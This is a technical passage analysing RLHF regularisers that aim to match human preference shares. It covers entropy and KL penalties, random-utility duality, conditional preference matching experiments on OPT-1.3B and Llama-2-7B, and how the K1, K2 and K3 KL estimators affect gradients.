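W(r) = max over π of [Σ π_i r_i + Ω(π)].

Raise one reward r_i by a tiny amount. If the policy stays the same, the score rises by π_i times that amount. The policy will also adjust, but it was already at a maximum, so the adjustment adds only a second-order amount. The derivative of W with respect to r_i is therefore π_i, the optimal probability of response i. (This assumes that the optimum is unique and changes smoothly with the rewards.)

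The optimal policy is thus the gradient of W, the list of its derivatives. Differentiating again gives

∂π_i/∂r_j = ∂²W/∂r_i∂r_j = ∂π_j/∂r_i

because the order of differentiation does not matter. A small rise in B's reward must take as much probability from A as the same rise in A's reward takes from B.

For the generalised rule, ∂π_i/∂r_j = −g(r_i) · g′(r_j)/S². This is symmetric in i and j only if g′(r_i)/g(r_i) = g′(r_j)/g(r_j). Since this must hold for any rewards, g′/g must be constant, so g must again be exponential. In the example with g(r) = r and rewards of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, raising A's reward by 0.01 lowers B's probability by about 0.3 percentage points, while raising B's reward by 0.01 lowers A's by about 0.7 points.

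With two responses, symmetry is equivalent to the earlier requirement that adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing. With three or more, it is stricter. Consumer researchers have studied decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar option look better. Suppose people choose by the exponential rule, but A's effective reward is r_A + 0.5 · (r_A − r_C), so A looks better when the similar option C is worse. Adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities, but the rule is not symmetric. When all three rewards are zero, raising C's reward by 0.01 lowers A's probability by about 0.22 percentage points, while raising A's reward by the same amount lowers C's by about 0.17. No regulariser can reproduce this rule unless the regulariser depends on the rewards.

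W must also be convex, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in the rewards. Raising a response's reward therefore never lowers that response's probability. Symmetry and convexity are sufficient as well as necessary for a smooth rule defined for all rewards. If the matrix of derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite, the rule is the gradient of some convex W, and we can construct Ω from W.

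### Changing the reward instead of the regulariser

A designer who believes in the generalised model can still match it, because g(r) = exp(log g(r)). The generalised rule is the exponential rule applied to a transformed reward, log g(r), so the designer can maximise

E[log g(r(x,y))] + entropy.

For g(r) = r and rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the transformed rewards are −0.357 and −1.204. Their gap is 0.847, as in the running example, and the optimum gives A 70%. Doubling the original rewards adds 0.693 to both transformed rewards, which does not change the optimum. In the earlier recipe for arbitrary targets, this is a regulariser that depends on the reward, so the symmetry condition does not restrict it.

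The transformation also shows that the generalised model predicts no new patterns of choice. The odds between two responses still don't depend on what else is on offer, and no choice of g can represent cyclic preferences. If two reward models can each represent any reward function, one trained with g and one trained with the exponential can fit any set of comparisons equally well. Where the first assigns a reward r, the second will assign log g(r). Xiao and colleagues leave open which g best describes human preferences, but we cannot determine this from comparisons alone. The choice of g could still affect how a real network generalises from limited data.

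### Random utility

Economists usually model variation in choices by adding noise to the rewards. In an additive random utility model, a person gives response i the utility r_i + ε_i and picks the response with the highest utility. The noise terms ε_i can have any joint distribution that does not depend on the rewards. The choice probabilities are the same whether the noise describes lasting differences between people or one person's changing moods.

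Every such model has a matching regulariser, under mild conditions on the noise. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved this in 2002, in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, a paper on how players learn in games. The construction begins with the expected utility of the chosen response,

W(r) = E[max over i of (r_i + ε_i)].

A tiny increase in r_i raises the maximum only when the person would already choose response i, so the derivative of W with respect to r_i is the probability of choosing i. The choice probabilities are again the gradient of a convex function, here W.

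Now define the convex conjugate of W,

W*(π) = max over r of [Σ π_i r_i − W(r)]

and use Ω(π) = −W*(π) as the regulariser. By the definition of a maximum, W*(π) is at least Σ π_i r_i − W(r) for the actual rewards r. Rearranging gives

Σ π_i r_i − W*(π) ≤ W(r).

So no policy can score above W(r). A policy π reaches that score only if the actual rewards r attain the maximum in the definition of W*, which happens when π equals the gradient of W at r. The entries of that gradient are the human choice probabilities, so the optimal policy matches them for every reward function.

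Raising the policy's score requires the derivative of W*(π) with respect to each response's probability. These derivatives are the rewards that would lead people to choose responses with the policy's current probabilities. Training raises a response's probability if its actual reward exceeds this implied reward by more than the average, and lowers it if the excess is below average. At the optimum, the actual and implied rewards differ only by a constant shared across responses.

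### Gumbel noise gives entropy

The entropy bonus comes from one particular noise distribution. Suppose that the noise terms are independent and each follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most z is exp(−e^(−z)). The probability that every r_i + ε_i is at most z is the product of the separate probabilities:

exp(−e^(−z) · Σ exp(r_i)).

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp(r_i). A Gumbel variable has a mean of about 0.577, so

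W(r) = log Σ exp(r_i) + 0.577.

Differentiating gives exp(r_i)/Σ exp(r_j), the Plackett–Luce formula. For the conjugate, the rewards that lead people to choose with probabilities π are r_i = log π_i, up to a shared constant. Substituting them gives

W*(π) = Σ π_i log π_i − 0.577

and −W* is the entropy plus a constant. If the noise is τ times as large, the same steps give τ times the entropy. The correct entropy weight is therefore the scale of the noise in people's choices, measured in the same units as the reward.

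The optimum of KL-regularised RLHF is also the choice distribution of a random utility model, in which each member of a population assigns response i a utility of r_i + β · log π_ref(i) plus Gumbel noise of scale β.

### Normal and correlated noise

If the noise is normally distributed, the result is the probit model. With two responses, the probability of choosing A is Φ(d/s), where d is the reward gap, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Working through the conjugate gives

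Ω = s · φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

where p is the probability of A and φ is the bell curve itself. Its derivative is −s · Φ⁻¹(p), so the optimum satisfies d = s · Φ⁻¹(p), as it should.

A designer who fits rewards with the normal curve and then uses the ordinary entropy bonus will miss the target. With s = 1, a 70–30 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.524 instead of 0.847. The table shows A's share at the optimum with entropy at its usual weight and with the weight reduced to 0.619, which gives the correct share for the 70–30 pair.

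| People who prefer A | Entropy, weight 1 | Entropy, weight 0.619 | Probit regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.3% | 60.1% | 60% |
| 70% | 62.8% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 90% |
| 99% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 99% |

Most of the error comes from the scale of the rewards. Once the weight is right for one typical pair, entropy regularisation stays close to the target except for small minorities, where it more than doubles a 1% share. A designer therefore gains more by checking that scale than by choosing between the logistic and normal curves.

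The two models also differ when a third response appears. Suppose people split 70–30 between A and B, and then a third response, C, is added with the same reward as B. With independent Gumbel noise, A's share falls to 53.8% and its odds against B stay at 2.33 to 1. With independent normal noise, A's share falls to 55.7% and its odds against B rise to 2.51 to 1.

Correlated noise makes a much larger difference. If B and C are two versions of the same opinion, someone who likes B will usually like C as well, and C should take most of its support from B. Economists often model this with the nested logit, which puts similar options in a group. Its regulariser is

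Ω = entropy between groups + ρ · average entropy within groups

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the options in a group are more alike. At ρ = 1, this is ordinary entropy. With B and C in one group and A on its own, A's share is 53.8% at ρ = 1, 62.3% at ρ = 0.5 and 68.5% at ρ = 0.1. As ρ approaches zero, it returns to the original 70%.

The group regulariser's penalty on B's probability depends on C's probability, so the regulariser does not have the form Σ π_i R_i(π_i). It doesn't contradict the theorem that only −log π matches the Plackett–Luce target, because its target is different. But the designer has to decide in advance which responses belong together, and can learn little about this from comparisons of isolated pairs.

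Normal noise also makes implied rewards harder to compute. With Gumbel noise, the implied reward for a response is log π, which a language model already calculates for everything it generates. No comparable formula exists for normal noise when there are many responses, and finding one reward means solving for all of them together. That is impossible over every string a language model could produce, so a designer would have to use approximations or a short list of candidates.

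### Regularisers that no population matches

*On the relation between several discrete choice models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2017) shows that with two options, additive random utility models and regularised choice produce the same set of choice rules. With three or more options, regularised choice also produces rules that no additive random utility model can.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that, with four or more options, no noise distribution gives the same choice probabilities as the regulariser Ω(π) = Σ log π_i. This regulariser is, up to scale and a constant, a forward KL penalty towards a uniform reference model.

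Under random utility, a small improvement in B attracts people from A only if A and B were nearly tied as their favourites. An improvement in C can only shrink that group, since some of its members will now prefer C, so it cannot make A's share more sensitive to B's reward. Under forward KL it can, for example when D has a 70% share and A, B and C have 10% each. This is another objection to forward KL for a designer who wants to reproduce how a population chooses, and a neutral reference model does not remove it.

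*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies regularisers that apply the same function to each response's probability, which is the prompt-dependent class that Xiao and colleagues began with. The paper shows which patterns of choice they can produce. One of its conditions relaxes the Plackett–Luce requirement that the odds between two options never change. The first-order condition shows what replaces it. Let m(π) be minus the derivative of πR(π). At the optimum,

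m(π_A) − m(π_B) = r_A − r_B

whatever else is available, as long as both probabilities are positive. With entropy, m is the logarithm plus a constant, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays fixed. With R = −π/2, m(π) = π, so the difference stays fixed instead. A 70–30 split becomes 60–20–20 when C joins with the same reward as B, and A's odds against B rise from 7 to 3 to 3 to 1.

### Training losses and choice rules

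For methods such as DPO, which learn directly from comparisons, the choice of regulariser affects the training loss. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes this for Bregman divergences, a family of distances each generated by a convex function ψ. The distance from π_ref to π is ψ(π) minus the value at π of the linear approximation to ψ around π_ref. Negative entropy generates the KL divergence, which the paper pairs with DPO's logistic loss. The squared length of the probability vector generates squared Euclidean distance, which the paper pairs with the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

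To connect the loss to the reward, Mohri and Zhong assume that the preferred response wins with probability exp(−L(u)), where L is the loss and u is the response's reward advantage. This is a valid model of choice only if the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one, so that exp(−L(u)) + exp(−L(−u)) = 1. The logistic loss meets this condition and gives the Bradley–Terry model. IPO's squared loss, (u − β/2)², fails it because, with β = 1, two responses with equal rewards would each beat the other 78% of the time. IPO may still train good models, but this assumption doesn't show that its optimum reproduces anyone's preference shares.

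Squared Euclidean distance does match a different choice rule. If the penalty is half the squared distance from a uniform reference model and β = 1, the regulariser is R = −π/2 up to a constant, as in the failed example. With two responses and a reward gap d between −1 and 1, the optimum gives A a probability of ½ + d/2. People choose A with the same probability if the difference between their two noise terms is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1. The regulariser proposed for g(r) = r is therefore correct for a rule based on reward differences, but the generalised model uses reward ratios.

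A non-uniform reference model also breaks this match, but by adding to probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the running example, A's reward advantage of 0.847 adds about 42 percentage points to its reference probability. A reference probability of 10% becomes 52.4%, and one of 90% rises to the 100% limit.

### Rational inattention

The KL optimum also appears in economics as a description of sensible behaviour under uncertainty. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider a person who doesn't know how good each option is and can pay to find out. The cost is κ times the amount of information gathered, measured by the mutual information between the options' values and the person's choice. If the options turn out to have values v_i, the best strategy chooses option i with probability

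P_i · exp(v_i/κ) / Σ P_j · exp(v_j/κ)

where P_i is how often the person chooses option i on average, across all the situations that might arise.

This formula gives the optimum of KL-regularised RLHF when P is the reference model, v is the reward and κ is β. On this reading, the reference model represents the policy's habits and β sets how strongly departures from them are penalised. This gives a coherent reason to let the reference probabilities affect the answer, and it resembles the Bayesian defence of the same formula.

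But a rationally inattentive person's habits, the probabilities P_i, are part of the best strategy and must equal the average of the choices that result from them. Suppose that κ = 1 and two situations are equally likely. A is better by 0.847 in the first, and B is better by the same amount in the second. A person whose habits give A a probability of 90% would choose it 95.5% of the time in the first situation and 79.4% in the second. The average is 87.4%, so the habits don't match the choices they produce. If the person repeatedly replaced the old habits with the new average, the habits would approach 50%, and the person would choose the better option 70% of the time in each situation. Standard RLHF has no such correction, because π_ref stays fixed.

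Randomness also means something different in the two cases. A rationally inattentive person always wants the better option but sometimes picks the worse one, because working out which is better takes attention. A designer who wants to match preference shares treats the 30% who choose B as having a legitimate preference.

If annotators choose this way, their habits end up in the reward model. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons would give a reward of v_i/κ + log P_i, provided P stays the same across comparisons. The preference-matching policy would then reproduce the annotators' choices, including the effect of habit, and a KL penalty would add a bias toward responses that are probable under the reference model.

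## Matching preferences over real text

The exact optimum of expected reward plus entropy is the target distribution, with no influence from the reference model. But when Xiao and colleagues trained language models on this objective, the models produced broken text. Asked which film won an Academy Award in 1955, Llama-2-7B answered "The movie that" and stopped. Asked why birds migrate, it repeated itself and then produced the word "thank" over and over.

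Xiao and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to a text's tokens. For a response of L tokens it is π(y|x)^(−1/L), so a perplexity of 7 means that the tokens' geometric mean probability is one in seven. On 12,500 test samples, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,343 after preference-matching training and about 7 after KL-regularised RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

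### Too many possible strings

The target gives every string a weight of exp(r), so a group of strings can get most of the probability either because its members have high rewards or because it has many members. Nonsensical strings can therefore get most of the probability even if their rewards are low, because they far outnumber meaningful ones.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. Suppose that 10^30 of them are sensible answers to a given prompt. (This number is only an illustration.) Suppose also that all the sensible strings have the same reward and all the others share a lower one. The sensible strings then get half the total probability only if

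exp(reward gap) = 10^90 / 10^30,

which makes the gap 60 × ln 10, or about 138. With a gap of 128, the sensible strings get about 0.005% of the probability, and with a gap of 148 they get all but 0.005%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 138 means that people prefer the sensible string by odds of 10^60 to 1. No set of comparisons could establish such a number, because people would choose the sensible string every time whether the gap was 15 or 150. Preference datasets also contain few random strings, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the reward model generalises badly to them. Some training code limits rewards to a fixed range, such as −5 to 5, which would cap the gap at 10.

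Longer responses need a larger gap. In the example, each token adds about 6.9 to the required gap, so a 100-token response would need a gap of about 690 if the number of sensible strings grew at the same rate. Each extra token also multiplies the total number of strings by 32,000, so if all rewards were equal, the optimal policy would nearly always produce the longest response allowed.

KL-regularised RLHF avoids the problem because it weights strings by their reference probabilities, which add up to one however many strings there are. If all rewards are equal and the reference model produces nonsense once in a million responses, the optimal policy does too. This weighting keeps nonsense rare, but it also biases the policy towards common phrasings.

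Weakening the reference term while still filtering out nonsense reduces the bias only slightly in these examples. One way to weaken it is to raise the reference probabilities to a power γ and keep the entropy weight at one. If the reference model spreads one millionth of its probability evenly over the nonsense and the rest evenly over the sensible strings, and all rewards are equal, the sensible strings get most of the probability only when γ is above 0.91. In the running example, where the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the optimum at γ = 0.91 gives A 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% under the full KL penalty and 70% at the target.

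Slocum and colleagues used much weaker reference terms without getting mostly nonsense. Their method trains on pairs of real responses, which should do little to make random strings more likely, so it probably never came near the optimum that this calculation describes.

The count fits OPT-1.3B's perplexity of 2,343 well, but it doesn't explain why Llama-2-7B repeated a single word. An optimum made up mostly of random strings would produce random-looking text. Repetition looks more like an error in the reward model or a fault in training.

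### Conditional preference matching

The Plackett–Luce model describes a choice among available options. Nobody chooses an answer from a list of 10^90 strings, so it makes sense to match preferences only among responses a person might seriously consider. Xiao and colleagues call this conditional preference matching.

Let M(x) be the set of responses to prompt x that count as meaningful. The ideal objective would maximise expected reward plus entropy while forbidding every response outside M(x). This would require a separate constraint for nearly every string, which is too many to optimise directly, so Xiao and colleagues replace the ban with a penalty. The regulariser remains −log π(y|x) inside M(x) and becomes −log[π(y|x)/ε] outside it, where ε is a small positive number.

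To find the optimum, let w(y) equal 1 inside M(x) and ε outside. Both cases then fit into one objective,

E[r(x,y) + log w(y) − log π(y|x)],

and the same rearrangement as before gives

π(y|x) = w(y) · exp(r(x,y)) / Σ w(y′) · exp(r(x,y′)).

Any two responses inside M(x) have w = 1, so the odds between them are exactly the preference odds. As ε approaches zero, the policy stops producing anything outside M(x).

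The theorem holds for any choice of M(x). It guarantees correct proportions within the set, but the set may omit responses people care about, and the theorem gives no guarantee for minority opinions outside it.

A constant ε would have to be extremely small. With 10^90 nonsense strings, 10^30 sensible ones and equal rewards, ε must be below 10^−60 for the sensible strings to get more than half of the probability. Xiao and colleagues instead set ε to the response's reference probability, π_ref(y|x). If all rewards are equal, the strings outside M(x) then get no more probability in total than a single string inside it.

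They also use the reference model to define M(x), as the set of responses for which π_ref(y|x) is at least some threshold α. The complete regulariser is

−log π(y|x) if π_ref(y|x) ≥ α, and
−log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] if π_ref(y|x) < α.

The second line is the KL penalty with β = 1. The odds between A and B at the optimum depend on which of them reach the threshold.

| Responses that reach α | Odds of A against B at the optimum |
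|---|---|
| Both | preference odds |
| Neither | reference odds × preference odds |
| Only A | preference odds ÷ π_ref(B) |
| Only B | preference odds × π_ref(A) |

In the running example, 70% of people prefer A, and one reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. If the threshold α is 0.05, both responses qualify and the optimum is exactly 70–30. If α is 0.3, only A qualifies. The odds are then 7/3 divided by 0.1, or 23.3 to 1, and A's share is 95.9%, slightly further from the target than under the ordinary KL penalty. With the reference model that gives A only 10% of the time, the same threshold lowers A's share to 18.9%, compared with 20.6% under KL. So a threshold between the two responses' reference probabilities makes the bias worse by penalising the response that the reference model already gives less often.

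### Whole responses or single tokens?

The definition compares α with the probability of a whole response, but the experiments set α to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, far above the probability of any long response. If a typical token has a probability of 0.35, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−46. M(x) would then be empty for almost every prompt, and the method would be identical to KL-regularised RLHF with β = 1.

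The trained models differed greatly from the KL models, so the code must have compared α with something else. It most likely used the probabilities of single tokens, since RLHF code usually calculates the KL penalty token by token, and thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 are reasonable for next-token probabilities.

This changes the optimum. Adding up the token-level terms gives the same objective as before, except that w(y) is now the product of only those token reference probabilities that are below α, whereas a KL penalty with β = 1 includes them all. The odds between two responses match preferences exactly only if their values of w are equal, for example because neither contains a token below the threshold. If one contains a single extra token with a reference probability of 0.01, the odds are off by a factor of 100.

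Few responses contain no unlikely tokens. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so at any position at most ten tokens can reach a threshold of 0.1, and at most three can reach 0.3. Only one can reach 0.5, unless two tokens each have a probability of exactly one half. In practice, at most one complete response qualifies at α = 0.5, the one that takes the reference model's most probable token at every position. Guaranteeing correct proportions within a set of one response is trivial, so exact matching cannot explain any improvement the method achieves at that setting.

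The token-level version also has side effects. Suppose the reference model gives one token 40%, another 20% and forty others 1% each. If the rewards are equal and every choice leads to similar continuations, the optimal next-token probabilities are as follows.

| Threshold | 40% token | 20% token | Forty others together | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, same as KL here | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.53 |
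| α = 0.3 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 1.82 |
| α = 0.1 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 1.64 |

Entropy falls even though the method adds an entropy bonus. A language model's variety comes largely from its long tail of unlikely tokens, and those tokens keep their full penalty while the likely ones lose theirs. With α = 0.1, the two likely tokens become equally probable, which adds a little entropy, but the tail shrinks, which removes more.

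The method should also lengthen responses. Before rescaling, the weights in the example add up to 1 under KL, 1.6 with α = 0.3 and 2.4 with α = 0.1. If later positions have the same totals, writing ten more tokens multiplies the total weight of the possible continuations by about 110 at α = 0.3 and 6,300 at α = 0.1. Under KL the total stays at 1, so longer responses don't gain this advantage.

### Training runs on OPT and Llama

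Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on the full HH-RLHF dataset, which has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. Each reward model had the same architecture as the language model it was used to train, except for the output layer. The researchers stopped training the reward models early to limit overfitting. For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO on four A100 GPUs with the standard settings of DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source RLHF package.

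To compare the models with the target, they defined a preference-matching divergence. For each test prompt, take two generated responses and calculate the first one's share of the pair's combined probability under the language model:

p_LM = π(y_1|x) / [π(y_1|x) + π(y_2|x)].

The reward model gives a corresponding share, p_reward = σ(r_1 − r_2). The divergence for each prompt is KL(p_LM‖p_reward), and the reported number is the average over the test prompts. Zero is a perfect match. If the language model gives A 95.5% and the reward model gives it 70%, the divergence is 0.210.

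The table gives the results with the learned rewards at their original scale.

| Model and method | Divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
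| OPT-1.3B, α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, α = 0.3 | 0.97 | 257 | 7.94 | 1.20 |
| OPT-1.3B, α = 0.1 | 1.10 | 257 | 20.82 | 0.60 |

Conditional preference matching had a lower divergence than KL at every threshold. Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with rewards two and ten times as large, and it again had the lower divergence, in all 18 combinations of model, threshold and reward scale. On Llama-2-7B the whole distribution of divergences moved towards zero, so the improvement was not confined to a few prompts. They recommend thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, which keep most of the improvement without the jump in perplexity at 0.1.

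The other columns fit the token-level explanation. As the threshold falls, responses get longer and entropy drops, in the same order as in the example with 42 tokens. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that entropy is lower because the method concentrates on responses whose probability exceeds α.

The paper also reports each model's KL divergence from the reference model. Adding this to the entropy gives the average of −log π_ref over the policy's own output. (The reported values are around 1 for responses of more than 100 tokens, so they must be averages per token.) For Llama-2-7B, the sum falls from 1.06 under KL to 0.78 at α = 0.1. The typical token's probability under the reference model therefore rose from about 35% to 46%, even though the method was meant to reduce that model's influence.

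Perplexity and entropy move in opposite directions in the table, probably because the perplexities measure how well each model predicts the responses already in the test set. On a model's own output, perplexity is roughly the exponential of entropy per token, so the two would fall together. If that explanation is right, Llama-2-7B loses little of its ability to predict ordinary text at a threshold of 0.3 and much more at 0.1.

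### How much better is the match?

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 29% to 41%, which are the best results for each model and come from different reward scales. The next table compares KL with the best of the three thresholds at each scale.

| Rewards multiplied by | Llama-2-7B | Reduction | OPT-1.3B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 30% | 1.17 → 0.89 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.98 → 1.46 | 26% | 1.20 → 0.97 | 19% |
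| 10 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 13% | 1.16 → 0.68 | 41% |

Multiplying the rewards changes the target as well as the training. At ten times the original scale, a predicted split of 70–30 becomes 99.98–0.02, so OPT-1.3B's 41% improvement is progress towards a target that puts nearly all its probability on the response the reward model prefers. At the original scale, where the target keeps the learned splits unchanged, the improvements are 30% and 24%.

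The remaining divergences are also large. For comparison, suppose that the reward model's shares for the first response are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A language model that gave both responses in every pair equal probability would have an average divergence of 1 − ln 2, or 0.31. One that put all its probability on one response in each pair, chosen without regard to reward, would average 1. Llama-2-7B's best result at the original scale, 1.57, is worse than either. The real reward shares may be more lopsided, which would raise both figures, but the equal-probability model would score as badly as 1.57 only if the reward model typically favoured one response by about 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues compare their method only with KL-regularised RLHF, so the experiments show that it beats a poor baseline but not that it comes close to the target.

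Length could account for part of the improvement, because longer responses tend to have far lower probabilities. The KL models' responses averaged about 100 tokens, so two responses could differ greatly in length. At α = 0.1 and 0.3, responses averaged 254 to 257 tokens, so nearly all of them probably ran to the generation limit. Two responses of equal length have more similar probabilities even if the policy has learned nothing new about preferences. Comparing only pairs of equal length would separate the effect of length from that of learned preferences.

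The longer text is itself a drawback. A user who asks a short question may not want 254 tokens, and a response that stops only at the limit may end mid-sentence. Perplexity doesn't measure either problem.

The divergence, like the reference models' histograms, measures exact strings, so it can fail to reflect a change in how often the model recommends A or B. For the restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, a better test would be to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it recommends each dish.

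The experiments compare each language model with its reward model, not with people, although an announcement by the University of Pennsylvania, where the research took place, describes the method as aligning language models with human preferences while preserving the diversity of the feedback. If the reward model misjudges how opinion splits, a language model with a perfect score reproduces the mistake. A direct test would collect fresh human choices on a set of questions and compare how often people chose each answer with how often the model gives it.

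Both models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. Meta released OPT in 2022 and Llama 2 in 2023, and current models are far more capable. Xiao and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more, reasoning that RLHF generally works better at scale. Better reward models might detect nonsense more reliably, but the number of strings grows exponentially with length, so a larger model would still need some way to exclude most of them.

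### Putting a floor under quality

Xiao and colleagues concede that judging naturalness by reference probability is somewhat arbitrary. A response can have low probability under the reference model because it is nonsense, is long or expresses an unusual view, and a single threshold can't distinguish these cases.

Another option is to maximise entropy subject to a direct quality requirement, the idea behind *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026). How well any such approach could match preferences depends on whether the requirement applies to the average response or to each one.

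If the constraint applies to average reward, the designer maximises entropy while keeping expected reward above some level. Using a Lagrange multiplier gives an optimum proportional to exp(r/τ), where a stricter requirement means a smaller τ. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the weight chosen indirectly, and nonsense strings still vastly outnumber sensible ones. Even if the reward model scores sensible strings 14 points above nonsense, which means odds of about 1.2 million to 1, τ must be about 0.1 for the sensible 20-token strings to get half the probability. But τ = 0.1 also turns a 70–30 preference into 99.98% for the majority's choice, so raising average quality enough to exclude nonsense nearly eliminates the minority's choice as well.

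Restricting the policy to responses that pass a quality test avoids this problem. If the objective within that set is expected reward plus entropy, the optimum matches preferences exactly among the responses that pass. This is conditional preference matching with a different M(x). The test could check whether the text is fluent and answers the question, regardless of how common its opinion is. It would have to be very strict, because there are so many nonsense strings that even a tiny error rate could let through more bad strings than good ones. In the example with 10^90 strings, a test that wrongly passed one nonsense string in 10^50 would still admit 10^40 of them, compared with 10^30 sensible answers.

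The problem disappears when the designer can list the options. If a model has to choose among five dishes, the entropy bonus works on those five answers as the theorem describes. A separate step can then use the reference model to turn the chosen dish into a fluent reply, as long as the wording doesn't change the recommendation. This doesn't work for open-ended questions, where deciding which answers belong on the list is part of the task.

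## What training algorithms reach in practice

A training run can miss the optimum of its stated objective in three ways. The code may follow the gradient of a different objective, the run may stop too soon, or the model may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Training for longer helps only if the run stopped too soon.

### Estimating the KL penalty from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible string, so training code estimates the KL penalty from the responses the policy generates. Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as before. The usual estimates for one response, named after a blog post by John Schulman, are

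K1 = log u
K2 = ½ (log u)²
K3 = log u + 1/u − 1.

K1's average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average, because 1/u averages to Σ π · π_ref/π = 1. K2's average generally differs from the KL divergence. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, InstructGPT used K1 and DeepSeekMath, the model that introduced GRPO, used K3. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the switch to K3 varying less between samples and never being negative, which helps to stabilise training.

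In the running example with the reference model that gives A 90% of the time, the policy might currently give A 70% of the time. K1 is then −0.251 for A and 1.099 for B, and K3 is 0.034 for A and 0.432 for B. Averaged over the policy's samples, K1 and K3 both equal the true KL divergence of 0.154, while K2 averages 0.203.

### Why a correct value can have the wrong slope

Training uses the slope of the penalty, not its value. For any estimate k, the product rule gives

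∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π].

The first term accounts for changes in k, and the second for changes in how often the policy produces each response. Adding k to the training loss and differentiating automatically gives only the first term, because the samples are already fixed. Subtracting k from the reward as a plain number gives only the second.

For K1, the first term is E[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = 0, because the probabilities sum to one. Using K1 in the loss therefore only adds noise and does not pull the policy towards the reference model. Using K1 in the reward gives the full, correct gradient.

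For K3, the first term is

E[∇K3] = −E[(1/u) · ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

Using K3 in the loss penalises forward KL, even though K3's value estimates reverse KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this penalty is accidental, because multiplying K3's extra term, 1/u − 1, by any constant multiplies the strength of the penalty by that constant but leaves the estimate's average unchanged. K2's value is a biased estimate of reverse KL, but differentiating it in the loss gives the correct gradient for reverse KL.

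The table shows the average slope of each penalty with respect to A's log-odds when A's probability is 70% under the policy and 90% under the reference model. The last two columns give A's share where training settles if it starts at the reference model, with β = 1 and enough samples to remove the noise.

| Penalty in the code | Slope | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
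| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | −0.283 | 95.5% | 20.6% |
| K3 in the loss | −0.200 | 94.4% | 26.5% |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| K3 in the reward | −0.083 | 100% | 100% |

Putting K3 in the reward fails because K3 is positive whether the policy gives a response more often or less often than the reference model does. When the policy gives response B too rarely, K3 still penalises B, and the penalty grows as B becomes rarer. This pushes the policy away from the reference model.

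The preference-matching regulariser has the same weakness as K1. If the code adds log π to the loss and differentiates it, the entropy bonus has no effect on average and the policy ends up always giving A. Correcting the reward for the reference model's probabilities also works only if the penalty is reverse KL. With K3 in the loss, it leaves A at 56.9% in the 90% case instead of 70%.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. When the two policies are the same, the ratio is one and K3's value doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing second term to the gradient. The correction matters most for tokens that the policy now makes much less likely than the reference model does. If a token's probability is 0.001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model, uncorrected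 K3 in the loss gives it a weight of 100.

Most code sums the estimates token by token, which adds a further complication for long responses. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating each token's penalty separately ignores how an early token affects later penalties. With K3, each position has a forward KL penalty, but the preceding text comes from the policy, not the reference model, so the total isn't the gradient of forward KL over whole responses. The figures for K3 in the loss are therefore exact only when the answer is a single choice.

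### How much the coding error matters

Tang and Munos tested these predictions on a problem with 100 possible answers and random rewards. With more samples per update, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the KL optimum. Training with K3 in the loss levelled off short of that optimum and approached the forward KL optimum instead.

The error made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences nearly agree. It mattered more for a model of the same size trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while using K3 in the loss made little progress.

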